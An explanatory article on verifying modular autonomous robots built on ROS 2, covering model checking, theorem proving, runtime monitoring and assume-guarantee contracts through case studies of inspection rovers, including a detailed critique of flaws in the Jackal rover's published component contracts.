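# Compositional and heterogeneous verification of modular autonomous robots

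## Modular robots and the kinds of evidence about them

A modular autonomous robot runs separate programs for perceiving, deciding, planning and moving. Verifying it means checking that it meets its specification. One program may be a neural network, another a list of explicit rules and another a set of control equations, so engineers usually check them by different methods, which researchers call heterogeneous verification. In compositional verification, they then try to derive a property of the whole robot from the properties of its separately built components. The system claim is the property they want to establish, such as "the rover never comes too close to a storage drum". An assurance case is the structured argument that links this claim to its evidence. Much of the work concerns robots for places dangerous to people, such as nuclear waste stores and the surface of Mars.

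### Nodes, topics, services and actions

A common way to connect the programs is the Robot Operating System (ROS), a layer of communication software, with libraries and developer tools, that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. Its current generation is ROS 2. Each program in ROS is called a node. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a mobile robot with one node for processing camera images, one for combining sensor data into an estimate of the robot's state, one for generating motion plans and one for sending commands to the motors.

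Nodes exchange most of their data over named channels called topics. Any number of nodes may publish to a topic or subscribe to it without knowing which nodes are at the other end. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) explains that ROS 2 pairs publishers with subscribers by topic name and message type. Neither specifies what the numbers in a message mean, so two nodes can match while one sends metres and the other expects centimetres. This is one reason to write assume-guarantee contracts, which state what a component requires of its inputs and what it ensures about its outputs when those requirements are met.

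A service is a request followed by a response, useful for changing a setting or asking for a single computation. ROS 2 uses actions for long tasks, such as driving across a room. One node sends a goal and another reports progress and then a result. The first node can cancel the goal before the task finishes. Programmers see an action as one mechanism, but *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) describes how ROS 2 builds it from two topics and three services, so observing an action completely requires following five channels. The nodes of a running robot and the connections among them form its ROS graph.

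*Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) argues that this design makes code easier to reuse and test, and faults easier to isolate. It also concedes that one purpose-built program can run more efficiently for any single well-defined problem, and that it is harder to make a modular robot execute the same way every time, because nodes work at their own rates without waiting for one another. The way ROS 2 schedules work adds to this difficulty. The design also helps verifiers, because a new node can subscribe to a topic and record every message on it without changes to the rest of the robot.

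### Why decisions are often separate from control

A robot moves continuously, and a feedback controller repeatedly measures its state and adjusts the commands to its motors. A decision to change destination is a discrete jump from one course of action to another. Engineers can combine both in a single hybrid automaton, a state machine in which each state has its own equations of motion. But *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) points out that such automata scale poorly as the decisions grow more complex, and that they mix control code with decision-making code, which programmers would rather write and reuse separately.

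An alternative is to give the decisions to a separate component, often a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Beliefs are the information the program stores about itself and its surroundings, which may be false. Desires are long-term goals, and intentions are the goals the program is currently pursuing. The programmer writes plans, which are rules that determine the agent's actions from its beliefs and goals.

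Such an agent rarely needs exact sensor values. Other software converts the readings into yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is an obstacle ahead. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) puts this translation in a separate layer between the agent and the physical controls. This makes verification much easier, because a handful of yes-or-no facts has finitely many combinations, whereas the positions and speeds of a moving vehicle do not.

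Machine learning is another reason for the separation. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends explicit, rule-based ("symbolic") components for a robot's most consequential decisions, because people can inspect their logic. He would confine neural networks to jobs such as classifying images, which nobody knows how to reduce to rules. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, apply the same division to a rover in a nuclear waste store. However, the rules take work to write, and the decisions they produce are only as reliable as the information they receive. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method shows that the agent never deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe, but the effects of its decisions in the world require a separate analysis of the control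 system.

### What each method examines

Formal methods describe a system and its requirements mathematically and reason about the description. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveys 181 papers that apply formal methods to robots. Of these, 130 use model checking, 24 use runtime verification and 18 use theorem proving. Several formal approaches are combined in 31 of the papers.

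Model checking starts from a model that defines every possible execution of a system. A program then explores every reachable state of the model. If the required property fails, the tool typically prints a counterexample, the sequence of states that led to the failure. The search covers the whole model but nothing the modeller left out, such as a slipping wheel. The number of states also grows so fast with each added detail that the search can become impossible, which pushes modellers to leave out more. Some tools run the actual program through all its executions instead of using a separate model of the software. They are much slower and still need a stand-in for the program's environment.

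Theorem proving deduces a property from a description of the system, using software that checks the steps and sometimes finds them. One proof can cover infinitely many cases. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier work on an inspection rover. Model checking could not verify the rover's route planner on grids larger than 4 × 4, but a proof covered grids of any size. To obtain the proof, the researchers had to replace the original model of the planner with a more abstract one, which may have reduced its accuracy. Theorem proving also requires more training, and its results are harder to explain to people outside the field.

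Neither method, in its basic form, can show how likely a failure is, but probabilistic model checking can. Its models attach probabilities to the steps from one state to the next, and the result is often a number. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) give as a typical property that a server has at most a 0.02 chance of taking more than one second to respond. For a robot, the property might concern the chance of completing a mission before the battery is empty. PRISM is a widely used tool for such calculations. A variant, statistical model checking, simulates a sample of the model's executions and returns an estimate with a known margin of error. Both methods depend on the probabilities the modeller supplies, so a badly guessed failure rate makes the result unreliable, however precise the calculation.

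A runtime monitor checks the events of a single run of the real system, live or recorded, against a formal specification. It needs no model of the environment, because the real environment produces the events. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024) notes that this also avoids state explosion. The monitor's verdict covers only the events that reached it in that run, and other runs may go differently. Monitoring also uses some of the robot's memory and computing time.

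Simulation runs the robot's software, often the real code, against virtual sensors, motors and surroundings. It covers only a sample of possible runs, so it can miss a dangerous combination of circumstances. It also simplifies physics. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, lists friction, the deformation of materials and sensor noise among the reasons simulations differ from reality. How much this matters depends on what the engineer is looking for. Luckcuck cites a study in which a crude simulation reproduced all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field tests. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), practitioners found the gap between simulation and reality manageable for navigation. They worried mainly about perception, since the simulator lacked sensor noise and oversimplified the obstacles.

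Physical tests avoid the simulator's simplifications but cover far fewer cases. Trials take time and money, they are hard to repeat exactly, and some of the most informative ones are too dangerous to run. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) describe how realism increases from model checking to simulation to experiment, while the share of possible behaviour that engineers can examine generally falls.

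### Always, eventually and implies

Requirements for robots usually concern the order of events, and temporal logic is a notation for this. Three symbols are enough here:

- □*p*, "always *p*": *p* is true now and at every later moment.
- ♢*p*, "eventually *p*": *p* is true at some moment, now or later.
- *p* ⇒ *q*, "*p* implies *q*": whenever *p* is true, *q* is true as well.

The formula □¬*collision* means that there is never a collision, where ¬ stands for "not". Time in this logic usually advances in discrete steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* says that computer science mostly uses discrete models of time and the natural sciences mostly use continuous ones. Both kinds of model apply to a robot.

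Dennis's *Verifying Autonomous Systems* gives a small example that uses all three symbols. An agent has two plans. It stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and it follows a path if it believes there is one. The requirement is that the agent must try to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle, or □(*obstacle* ⇒ ♢*stop*). There are four cases to check: the agent believes there is only an obstacle, only a path, both, or neither. A mistake is likely when it believes there are both, because if the programmer gave the path plan the higher priority, the agent drives on towards the obstacle.

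The implication in the formula is true whenever its first half is false, so an agent whose obstacle sensor has failed satisfies the requirement without ever stopping. The formula also sets no deadline, because "eventually" allows any delay. Luckcuck and colleagues use "eventually" for components because a computation takes an unknown amount of time, and they intend that engineers may add real time limits later. Until they do, a robot that stops an hour after detecting the obstacle satisfies the requirement. The lack of a deadline also limits monitors. A monitor can report that □¬*collision* is violated as soon as a collision occurs, but while a run is unfinished and the robot has not stopped, its verdict on ♢*stop* has to be inconclusive because the robot may still stop later.

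### The Jackal mission

Luckcuck and colleagues apply their method to a simulated Jackal, a small wheeled rover, which inspects a nuclear waste store in the three-dimensional simulator Gazebo. The rover has to measure radiation at 12 waypoints, numbered 1 to 12. Waypoint 0 is the entrance, which also serves as the exit and the decontamination zone. The simulation includes no battery, and the researchers assume that the power lasts for the whole mission. There are four requirements:

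- **REQ1:** The robot should inspect each waypoint as long as the radiation there is not high ("red").
- **REQ2:** Each waypoint needs at least one inspection.
- **REQ3:** If the radiation at a waypoint is too high, the robot abandons the mission and returns to the entry point.
- **REQ4:** Eventually the robot will have inspected all waypoints, or the mission will have ended in failure because of high radiation.

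REQ4 has the form ♢(*all inspected* or *mission failed*), and so contains no time limit.

The researchers describe the software as four components. *Localisation* estimates the rover's position from its sensors. *Navigation* takes that estimate and a destination, plans the path with the standard ROS package move_base, and reports whether the rover has arrived. The *agent*, a BDI program written in the GWENDOLEN language, runs outside ROS and makes the decisions. It issues two commands, one to move to a place and one to inspect a waypoint. The *radiation sensor* component responds to the inspect command by classifying the reading as green, orange or red and confirming the inspection. The agent receives the output of both Navigation and the radiation sensor, then chooses the next command.

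### Four results in four vocabularies

Luckcuck and colleagues checked each component differently. They read the code for Localisation and observed that its message format can carry only one position at a time. They tested Navigation in simulation and measured distances in centimetres between the rover and its goal. They model checked the agent and obtained statements about its beliefs and actions. For the radiation sensor, they proved by hand which colour a short program assigns to each reading. None of these results is about a rover that inspects a waste store, and they acknowledge that the link between the components' contracts and the checks is not formal.

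The same difficulty arises when two formal models describe a single robot. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) uses two models of an inspection robot. The first is for exhaustive checks of logic and timing, and it leaves out random collisions, radiation spikes and loss of energy. The second, a PRISM model, includes random events of this kind. A property of the first model carries over to the second only if someone shows that the two agree on the relevant behaviour.

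In the Jackal mission, the meaning of "the rover is at waypoint 4" depends on the check. For Localisation, it means a pair of estimated coordinates. In the Navigation tests, it depends on the rover's distance from the waypoint, measured from the position that the simulator reports. In the model checking of the agent, it means that the agent believes the rover was going to waypoint 4 and has received a message from move_base that the movement succeeded. The agent's version can be true even if the rover stops 20 centimetres short. None of the four checks addresses whether a radiation reading taken there still counts as an inspection of waypoint 4.

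## Dividing the robot into parts and choosing a method for each

The Jackal's ROS graph has far more than four nodes, most of them from standard libraries, and writing and checking a contract for every one would take too long. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore reduce the graph by hand to a smaller system model before they verify anything. They don't write or check contracts for the nodes they leave out.

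### Reducing the ROS graph

The procedure is a heuristic with four steps:

1. Generate the graph. A standard tool, rqt_graph, draws the nodes and the connections between them. If the drawing is simple enough, it can serve as the system model unchanged.
2. Remove nodes that come from libraries the ROS community has found reliable in most cases, and nodes that are simple or have no effect on the properties in question.
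3. Merge related nodes into a compound node, which must keep all the information needed for verification and match what the original nodes do.
4. Add the parts that lie outside ROS, such as a decision-making agent or an image classifier, and describe how they communicate with the rest.

For the Jackal, the researchers merged the velocity controller and move_base into Navigation, and the nodes for inertial sensing and wheel odometry into Localisation. The agent does not run in ROS, so it was missing from the graph and they added it by hand.

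Each step can introduce an error. The graph shows only the nodes that are running when the engineer generates it, so a recovery program that starts only after a fault may be missing. The graph also shows little of what the nodes exchange. In the Jackal simulation, for example, a single topic called Snapshot carries the agent's commands, the rover's position, the radiation status and the inspection results.

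Removing a node from the model is the riskiest step because it amounts to assuming that the node always works, and no contract records that assumption. Luckcuck and colleagues give move_base as an example of a library that an engineer might omit, although they kept it in their model and tested it. Wide use is evidence that a library usually works under the conditions in which people have used it, but weaker evidence that it works with one robot's settings, such as how far from its goal the robot may stop and still report success.

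A good record may also belong to older software. ROS 2 robots generally navigate with Nav2, the successor to move_base. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (2023) explains that developers built Nav2 from scratch around behaviour trees, a way of organising a robot's actions, whereas move_base had a fixed state machine. Years of experience with move_base therefore do not carry over to Nav2. Nav2 has its own record, including a run longer than two marathons on a busy campus. But *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for automatic program repair, contains 33 real Nav2 bugs. Some leave the robot unable to reach its goal without a collision, and others crash part of the navigation software. The benchmark shows that serious faults remain despite wide use, though not how often Nav2 fails, because its bugs were selected.

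It can also be hard to tell that a node has no effect, so an engineer should check where its messages go before removing it. Even a node whose messages go unread uses processor time and can delay other nodes.

Merging hides the messages between the merged nodes. Suppose the path planner and the velocity controller use different units. A contract for Navigation covers only what enters and leaves the compound node, so a test would show that the rover fails to arrive but not which node is at fault. Luckcuck and colleagues allow for this by letting the engineer split a compound node later.

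The engineer has to describe any parts outside ROS by hand and cannot use rqt_graph to check the description. The connection between these parts and ROS is easy to forget. For example, a Java program links the Jackal's agent to ROS, but the four-component model has no component for this program, so no contract covers messages that the program loses or mistranslates.

Dividing a system can also expose problems in its design. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes verifying a nearly finished robotic arm for grasping spent rocket stages in orbit. The developers had no detailed requirements, so the verifiers drew a model of the architecture to assign requirements to components. Drawing the model led to a partial reorganisation of the software.

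### Matching the method to the component

Model checking suits a component with a finite and fairly small number of states. The Jackal's agent qualifies because it has only 12 waypoints and a few beliefs, but Luckcuck and colleagues had to replace each general statement about waypoints with a separate formula for every waypoint. To show that the agent could also be verified by another method, they wrote a second version in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier tries to prove that code meets the conditions written beside it. This version also has a fixed number of waypoints, but they note that small changes would extend the proof to a list of any length.

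The original GWENDOLEN agent has other advantages. Its model checker can check properties about the order of events, and it examines the program that controls the robot. Someone would have to rewrite the Dafny version by hand as a ROS node, and the proof would not cover mistakes in the rewriting.

The choice of method also depends on access to the code. *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (Farrell, Cardoso et al., 2019) sketches a planetary rover with four parts. The vision system is a black box whose code the verifiers cannot inspect, so they can only test it. The planner has a mathematical model, which suits theorem proving. The agent that selects a plan is suited to model checking. The hardware interface has code available but no formal specification, and the paper proposes testing it in simulation.

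A deadline like "the rover stops within half a second" requires a model with clocks, such as a timed automaton. A requirement about physical motion, like "the rover stops before it reaches the drum", also requires equations of motion, which a hybrid model can include. Luckcuck lists three established checks for feedback controllers: comparing the controller's model of the machine with real data, justifying any simplifications in the code, and showing that the controller tolerates differences between the model and the machine. A requirement about the chance of a failure calls for a probabilistic tool such as PRISM.

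Luckcuck writes that a key question for a neural network is whether it can classify two inputs differently when they look identical to a person. Techniques for testing this exist, but he also recommends designing the rest of the system to contain the network's errors, for example by checking its outputs while the robot runs.

More critical components should receive more verification effort. Luckcuck and colleagues consider the agent the Jackal's most critical component, because it makes the high-level decisions and does not build on existing ROS packages. They gave Localisation only a code review. They accept that a regulator might want more, such as trials with a physical robot.

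None of these criteria requires a single method per component. Farrell and colleagues argue that a proof is not automatically stronger evidence than a test, because a proof usually concerns an abstraction while a test concerns the real code. They prefer to apply several methods to each component, and they propose a score for this. Three categories of method (testing, simulation and formal methods) and four components give 12 combinations. They judge nine of these usable for their rover, which they report as 75% confidence. This score should not be read as the probability that the rover works, because it only counts methods, and a brief test adds as much to it as a complete proof.

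### Four methods on a simulated Curiosity rover

In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) applied four methods to one robot. Operators on Earth make most of the real Curiosity's decisions, and messages take 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. The researchers added a GWENDOLEN agent to an existing ROS simulation of the rover to make the decisions on board.

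The simulated rover starts at an origin and patrols three waypoints, A, B and C. It should skip a waypoint while the radiation there is high. It opens its arm and camera mast to collect data, but opening them is unsafe in wind. The agent controls the wheels, arm and mast through ROS actions. The researchers used these in place of the simulation's original services so that the agent could cancel a task midway.

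They checked the agent with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker that runs BDI programs through their possible executions. One of the properties was:

□(A<sub>rover</sub> *move_to_waypoint(C)* ⇒ ♢B<sub>rover</sub> *at(C)*)

Here A<sub>rover</sub> marks an action by the agent and B<sub>rover</sub> marks a belief. Whenever the agent commands a move to C, it eventually believes it is at C. As with the Jackal's agent, the belief may be false. AJPF's property language can describe only the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions, so the researchers needed other tools for the rest of the system.

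They used Dafny for the interface between the agent and its environment. They wrote a model of how the agent responds to its inputs and proved, among other things, that it selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are all ready:

`ensures (wheelsready && armready && mastready) == false ==> actions == []`

The empty brackets stand for an empty list of actions. Another proof showed that the modelled rover is never at waypoint B when the radiation there is too high. The model has the radiation at B decay over time, so it does not include a sudden rise while the rover is there.

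For the messages that start and finish actions, the researchers wrote a model in Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a notation for sequences of events in programs that run side by side. They built it from the rover's ROS code and checked it with the model checker FDR4. In each pair of nodes, a client sends a goal and a server carries it out. One property was that a client that sends a goal eventually receives a result. The paper illustrates this for the arm:

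`send_goal_arm?_ → executeGoal.arm → SKIP`

This describes a goal being sent, then execution, then termination. It has no event for the result, so it illustrates the start of the exchange better than it illustrates the property in the text.

Finally, the researchers used ROSMonitoring, a tool that checks ROS messages while the system runs, to test an assumption from the Dafny model. In that model, conditions at a waypoint count as "Fine" if wind speed and radiation are both below 5. The monitor checks this rule on the simulation's messages and also checks that neither reading is negative. The published part of the monitor's specification tests for readings up to 4, which matches "below 5" only if the readings are whole numbers. Monitoring was useful because most of the system was written in C++ or Python, and the researchers considered formal verification of that code infeasible at the time.

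Cardoso and colleagues acknowledge that they did not link the four sets of results, and leave this to future work. The Dafny model and the GWENDOLEN program are separate descriptions of the same decisions, so a proof that the model waits for the hardware does not establish that the program does. Similarly, a successful result from the wheels' server should lead the agent to believe that it is at C, but none of the checks connects that message in the CSP model to the belief in AJPF.

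### The inspection rover and the 4 × 4 grid

*Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) uses an invented example, a rover that moves around an indoor grid of known size, visits places that are hotter than expected, avoids obstacles and recharges when necessary. The team designed the rover in Simulink, a graphical tool for modelling a system as connected blocks, so they had no ROS graph to reduce.

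A hazard analysis shaped the division into components. It identified 25 hazards and led to three system requirements: the rover must not run out of battery, must not hit an obstacle, and must visit every reachable heat point. In response, the researchers added components such as a map validator, which checks that no two of the starting position, charger, obstacles and heat points share a cell. They also changed the design to suit their tools, for example by replacing pairs of coordinates with single index numbers, which were easier to reason about.

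They wrote 28 requirements in NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which accepts a restricted form of English and translates it into temporal logic. One requirement for the goal reasoning agent (GRA), the component that chooses the next destination, reads "if recharge GRA shall immediately satisfy goal = chargePosition". In FRET, this requirement applies only when the recharge signal changes from false to true, or at the start if the signal is already true. Taken alone, it would allow the agent to choose another goal one step later with the signal still on.

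Seven of the requirements referred to every item in a collection, such as every heat point. FRET could not express these directly, so the researchers used placeholders and filled them in afterwards. FRET can generate contracts for CoCoSim, a tool that translates Simulink models for the model checker Kind2. The researchers also used Event-B, a method for building models from sets and proving properties of them. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* notes that FRET has no automatic translation to Event-B, so the researchers had to write the Event-B properties by hand.

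Kind2 verified the battery requirement in seconds. The requirement to visit every reachable heat point was much harder to verify because it involves a loop in which the agent chooses a goal, the hardware interface reports whether the rover reached it, and the agent chooses again. Kind2 had to track the whole grid through many rounds of this loop. A 3 × 3 grid took minutes at most. Bourbouh and colleagues report 9.08 hours for a 4 × 4 grid, and for a 5 × 5 grid Kind2 had not finished after more than two days.

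The Event-B proofs covered six requirements for the planning component, including that no planned route contains a cell with a known obstacle and that the rover takes the shortest of the planned routes. These proofs hold for a grid of any size. Model checking is known to have stopped at 4 × 4 for two different requirements, the one about visiting every heat point and one that the goal reasoning agent always picks the hottest heat point it has not yet visited. Neither tool established that the rover visits every heat point on a 5 × 5 grid. The original paper therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the later claim by Luckcuck and colleagues that Event-B proved for any grid size what model checking could not.

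The Event-B proofs also concern a simplified planner. The model doesn't fix the size of the grid, so the results are general. It represents a route as a set of cells, and because a set has no order, the researchers had to add a condition that the cells can form a connected path. They compared the Event-B, Kind2 and Simulink models by manual review. If that review missed a difference, the proofs could be correct but not apply to the rover's actual planner.

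The collision requirement remained unproved for the whole rover because CoCoSim had no model of the vision system. A route can avoid an obstacle only if the vision system has put that obstacle on the map. The rover must also locate itself correctly, and Bourbouh and colleagues concluded that only physical tests could check whether it does.

### How many systems divide this way

To judge how widely their approach applies, Luckcuck and colleagues read 56 papers on the verification of autonomous systems, all from their 2019 survey, and decided whether the approach would suit the system in each. They did not repeat any of the verifications.

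| System in the paper | Number of papers | Would the approach suit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Modular system, or a component of one | 20 | Yes |
| Swarm or other distributed system | 20 | No |
| Fixed-size team of independent systems | 9 | Borderline |
| Monolithic system | 4 | No |
| Failed verification attempt | 1 | Borderline |

The published counts cover only 54 of the 56 papers, leaving two unexplained. Of the 20 suitable papers, ten verified a whole modular system, nine verified one component of a larger system and one monitored a modular system at runtime. Only three specifically involved ROS nodes. The suitable papers make up 36% of the 56, but the researchers were assessing their own approach on a sample of academic work, so this figure does not estimate the share of working robots that the approach would suit.

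The monolithic systems had no separate components to divide. Most were control systems with fairly simple behaviour, and their verification concentrated on avoiding obstacles.

The approach is hard to apply to swarms because it combines contracts along known connections, where the output of one named component is the input of another. In a swarm, the number of robots is unspecified, and each robot's neighbours may change as it moves. An engineer could write out the connections for ten robots in one arrangement, but the result would not apply to eleven robots, or to the same ten after they had moved. The properties of interest, such as whether the group stays together, also depend on interactions among many similar robots. The approach is easier to apply to a team of fixed size. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest treating each robot as a component that contains smaller components, although they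 have not yet extended their approach to do so.

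## Writing a contract for each component

The four sets of results for the Curiosity simulation stayed separate partly because each tool had its own notation. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore write every component's contract in the same notation, first-order logic, which combines "and", "or", "not" and "implies" with ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). They chose it because it is expressive and widely understood. Each contract states the properties to check, whether by proof or by simulation.

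### The form of a contract

A contract has an assumption A about the component's inputs *i* and a guarantee G about its outputs *o*:

∀ *i*, *o* · A(*i*) ⇒ ♢G(*o*)

If an input satisfies the assumption, the component eventually produces an output that satisfies the guarantee. If the input breaks the assumption, the contract requires nothing. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced this form with a small example, in which a route planner assumes that every obstacle reported to it exists and guarantees routes that avoid obstacles. If the detector reports an obstacle that isn't there, the planner's contract no longer applies.

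ROS components receive streams of messages. In Luckcuck and colleagues' version, a component takes one item from its input stream and adds at most one to its output stream. This makes bursts of messages awkward to describe. When a component has several input streams, its contract also doesn't specify which message arrives first.

The guarantee in the general formula contains only outputs, but the guarantees written for the Jackal had to include inputs too, because a rule like "inspect the waypoint you are at" relates an output to an input.

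### Connecting the contract to ROS topics

Engineers write these contracts in the ROS Contract Language (RCL), a plain-text form of the logic. An RCL contract lists the component's inputs, outputs and topics, any assumptions, and at least one guarantee. Three rules say how values in a ROS message correspond to variables in the contract:

- The scalar rule matches a single value to a single variable of the same type, such as an integer to an integer.
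- The collection rule matches a value to one member of a fixed set. The string "red" becomes *red* in the set {*red*, *orange*, *green*}. The developer has to decide what happens if the message contains some other string.
- The function rule matches the values in a message to the arguments of a function. Two coordinates become the arguments of *at*(*x*, *y*), which is true if the rover is at that point. If the message has extra values of the wrong type, the rule skips them.

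The function rule goes by type and order alone, so a message that lists *y* before *x* fits as well as a correct one.

The Jackal's commands needed a fourth rule because a move command carries a waypoint number in ROS but coordinates in the contract. The rule finds the coordinates with the inverse of *wayP*, the function from coordinates to waypoint numbers. However, *wayP* is declared to assign a waypoint number to every pair of real coordinates, so many points must share a number and the function has no inverse. Defining *wayP* only at the coordinates of the 13 waypoints would give it one.

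The VANDA tool reads RCL files, reports syntax errors, and generates runtime monitors from the guarantees. It uses the list of topics only for the monitors. Luckcuck and colleagues note that nothing automatically connects a contract to the ROS program, so they assume someone has implemented the matching rules correctly.

### The radiation sensor and its neighbours

The radiation sensor's inputs are a reading *r* and the agent's latest command. Its assumption is 0 ≤ *r*. Its guarantee is that, for every waypoint number *i*, if *command* = *inspect*(*i*), then all of the following hold:

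- *inspected*(*i*) = TRUE
- 0 ≤ *r* < 120 ⇒ *radiationStatus* = *green*
- 120 ≤ *r* < 250 ⇒ *radiationStatus* = *orange*
- 250 ≤ *r* ⇒ *radiationStatus* = *red*

The three ranges cover every permitted reading without overlapping, so the sensor always has exactly one correct colour to report. The English explanation beside the assumption reverses the inequality, describing a reading less than or equal to 0. The full proofs in the paper's appendix use thresholds of 10 and 20 instead of 120 and 250, so as printed they are about a different program, although the same reasoning works for either pair of numbers.

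The contract also leaves out the rover's location. If the sensor receives *inspect*(4) while the rover is at waypoint 5, it can satisfy the contract by marking waypoint 4 as inspected and reporting the colour for waypoint 5. When the command is to move, the contract allows any colour.

Localisation's contract has no real assumption, and it guarantees exactly one estimated position. It does not require the estimate to be close to the robot's true position, so a program that always reports the entrance would satisfy the contract.

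The formula in Navigation's contract is stricter than its description in words. According to the description, if the agent has told the rover to move to (*x*, *y*) and Localisation estimates that it is there, Navigation reports that the rover is at (*x*, *y*). The formula uses ⇔, "if and only if", so Navigation may report an arrival only while the current command is a move. Once the agent switches to *inspect*, *at* must be false for every position. But the agent's contract requires it to leave a waypoint only if it is at the waypoint and has inspected it. Read literally, the two contracts together never require the rover to move on after an inspection, unless the agent keeps using the earlier arrival message. Making *at* depend only on the estimated position would avoid the problem.

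### The agent's three guarantees

The agent's only assumption is that the radiation status is red, orange or green. Its guarantees are easier to read with four abbreviations:

- *here*(*i*): the rover is at a point that *wayP* maps to waypoint *i*.
- *danger*: the radiation status is red or orange.
- *exists*(*i*): some point has waypoint number *i*.
- *go*(*i*): the agent's command is to move to waypoint *i*.

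For every natural number *i*:

1. *here*(*i*) ∧ *inspected*(*i*) ∧ ¬*danger* ⇒ *go*(*i* + 1) ∨ (¬*exists*(*i* + 1) ∧ *go*(0)). After a safe inspection, the rover moves to the next waypoint, or to the exit if there is no next one.
2. *here*(*i*) ∧ ¬*inspected*(*i*) ⇒ *command* = *inspect*(*i*). At a waypoint it has not inspected, the rover inspects it.
3. *danger* ∨ ¬*exists*(*i* + 1) ⇒ *go*(0). If the radiation is dangerous or there are no more waypoints, the rover returns to the exit.

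Suppose the rover is at waypoint 4, has not inspected it, and the status is red. Guarantee 2 requires *inspect*(4) and guarantee 3 requires a move to waypoint 0. The agent can give only one command, so it must break its contract. The assumption permits this input, and the sensor's contract doesn't rule it out, since the status may be red before any inspection.

Guarantee 3 has a worse fault. It applies to every *i*, but nothing in it connects *i* to the rover's position. When *i* = 12, for example, ¬*exists*(13) is true wherever the rover is, because there is no waypoint 13, so the formula always requires a return to the exit. The original formula introduces two variables for the rover's coordinates but never uses them, which is a clue to the mistake.

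The obvious repair is to add *here*(*i*) to the second half of the condition, giving *danger* ∨ (*here*(*i*) ∧ ¬*exists*(*i* + 1)). This isn't enough. When the rover reaches waypoint 12, guarantee 2 tells it to inspect and the repaired guarantee 3 tells it to leave. Guarantee 1 already covers the end of the route, so it is simpler to delete that half of the condition and let danger take priority:

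- 2′. *here*(*i*) ∧ ¬*inspected*(*i*) ∧ ¬*danger* ⇒ *command* = *inspect*(*i*)
- 3′. *danger* ⇒ *go*(0)

The agent also needs to assume that the rover is at no more than one waypoint at a time and that waypoint 0 exists. The conditions of guarantees 1, 2′ and 3′ then never overlap, and the agent can always find a command that satisfies the contract.

This contract may still not be the one the engineer wants. Only red counts as high radiation in REQ1, but this contract also ends the mission when the radiation is orange. It also has no case for a finished mission. When the rover returns to waypoint 0 and the radiation there is green, guarantee 2′ requires it to inspect the entrance, and guarantee 1 then requires it to go back to waypoint 1. The GWENDOLEN program instead stops at the entrance.

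Luckcuck and colleagues could verify the agent despite the defects because each later version of the contract differs from the printed one. The formulas for the model checker add "no danger" to guarantee 2. The Dafny version returns a list of commands, which can contain both the inspection and the return to the exit. Its guarantee 1 is also weaker, because a move to any waypoint satisfies it. The formulas for the runtime monitor drop the clause about having no next waypoint but keep the conflict at an uninspected red waypoint. The researchers say the GWENDOLEN and Dafny agents obey the same contract, but they checked the two agents against different contracts.

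### Checking the contract itself

Cardoso and colleagues say that contracts should be checked for consistency before they guide any verification. A contract is consistent if at least one combination of inputs and outputs satisfies all of it. The Jackal agent's printed contract passes this weak test because the agent breaks no guarantee if it sends the rover to the exit when the rover is between waypoints.

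This contract lacks the stronger property of realizability. A contract is realizable if the component can produce a permitted output for every permitted input without knowing future inputs. The outputs *inspect*(4) and *go*(0) are both possible, but the contract permits neither at an uninspected red waypoint.

Software can check realizability. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) describes an algorithm that looks for a number *n* that meets two conditions. The component must be able to satisfy the contract for its first *n* steps, whatever permitted inputs arrive, and it must be able to extend any *n* correct steps by one more. If both conditions hold, the component can keep satisfying the contract forever. The algorithm's answers are correct, but for some contracts it never finishes. *Machine-Checked Proofs For Realizability Checking Algorithms* (2015) applies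 a version of it in three case studies, where the unrealizable contracts it found eventually led to a complete revision of the formal requirements.

*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check for a robot that helps people to dress. The study used FRET to formalise 146 requirements, but some had the same formal meaning, which left 117. The checker crashed on one group of related safety requirements and timed out on two others. In four more groups it found violations at the first moment, because nobody had written down what was true when the robot started.

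The check also found real conflicts. One requirement made the robot confirm a command immediately in an ambiguous or risky situation. Another made it use several modes of communication before confirming if the user's spoken commands were incomplete. When both applied, the robot had to confirm immediately, which left no time to use several modes first. Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the first requirement with one that also calls for several modes before confirmation. They repeated the check but do not report the result. The new requirement no longer makes the robot confirm anything, so on its own, a robot that never confirmed a command would satisfy it.

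Such a result is called vacuous, meaning that the implication is true only because its first half is never true. Luckcuck and colleagues expect the verification of individual components to exclude such cases, but one appears in their own model checking. Each of their formulas for guarantee 1 at waypoints 0 to 11 assumes that the agent believes it was going to waypoint *i* and does not believe it is going to waypoint 0. For *i* = 0 these conditions contradict each other, so the formula is true of any program. An engineer can detect this by using the model checker to test whether the conditions ever hold together. If they never do, the original result provides no evidence about the program.

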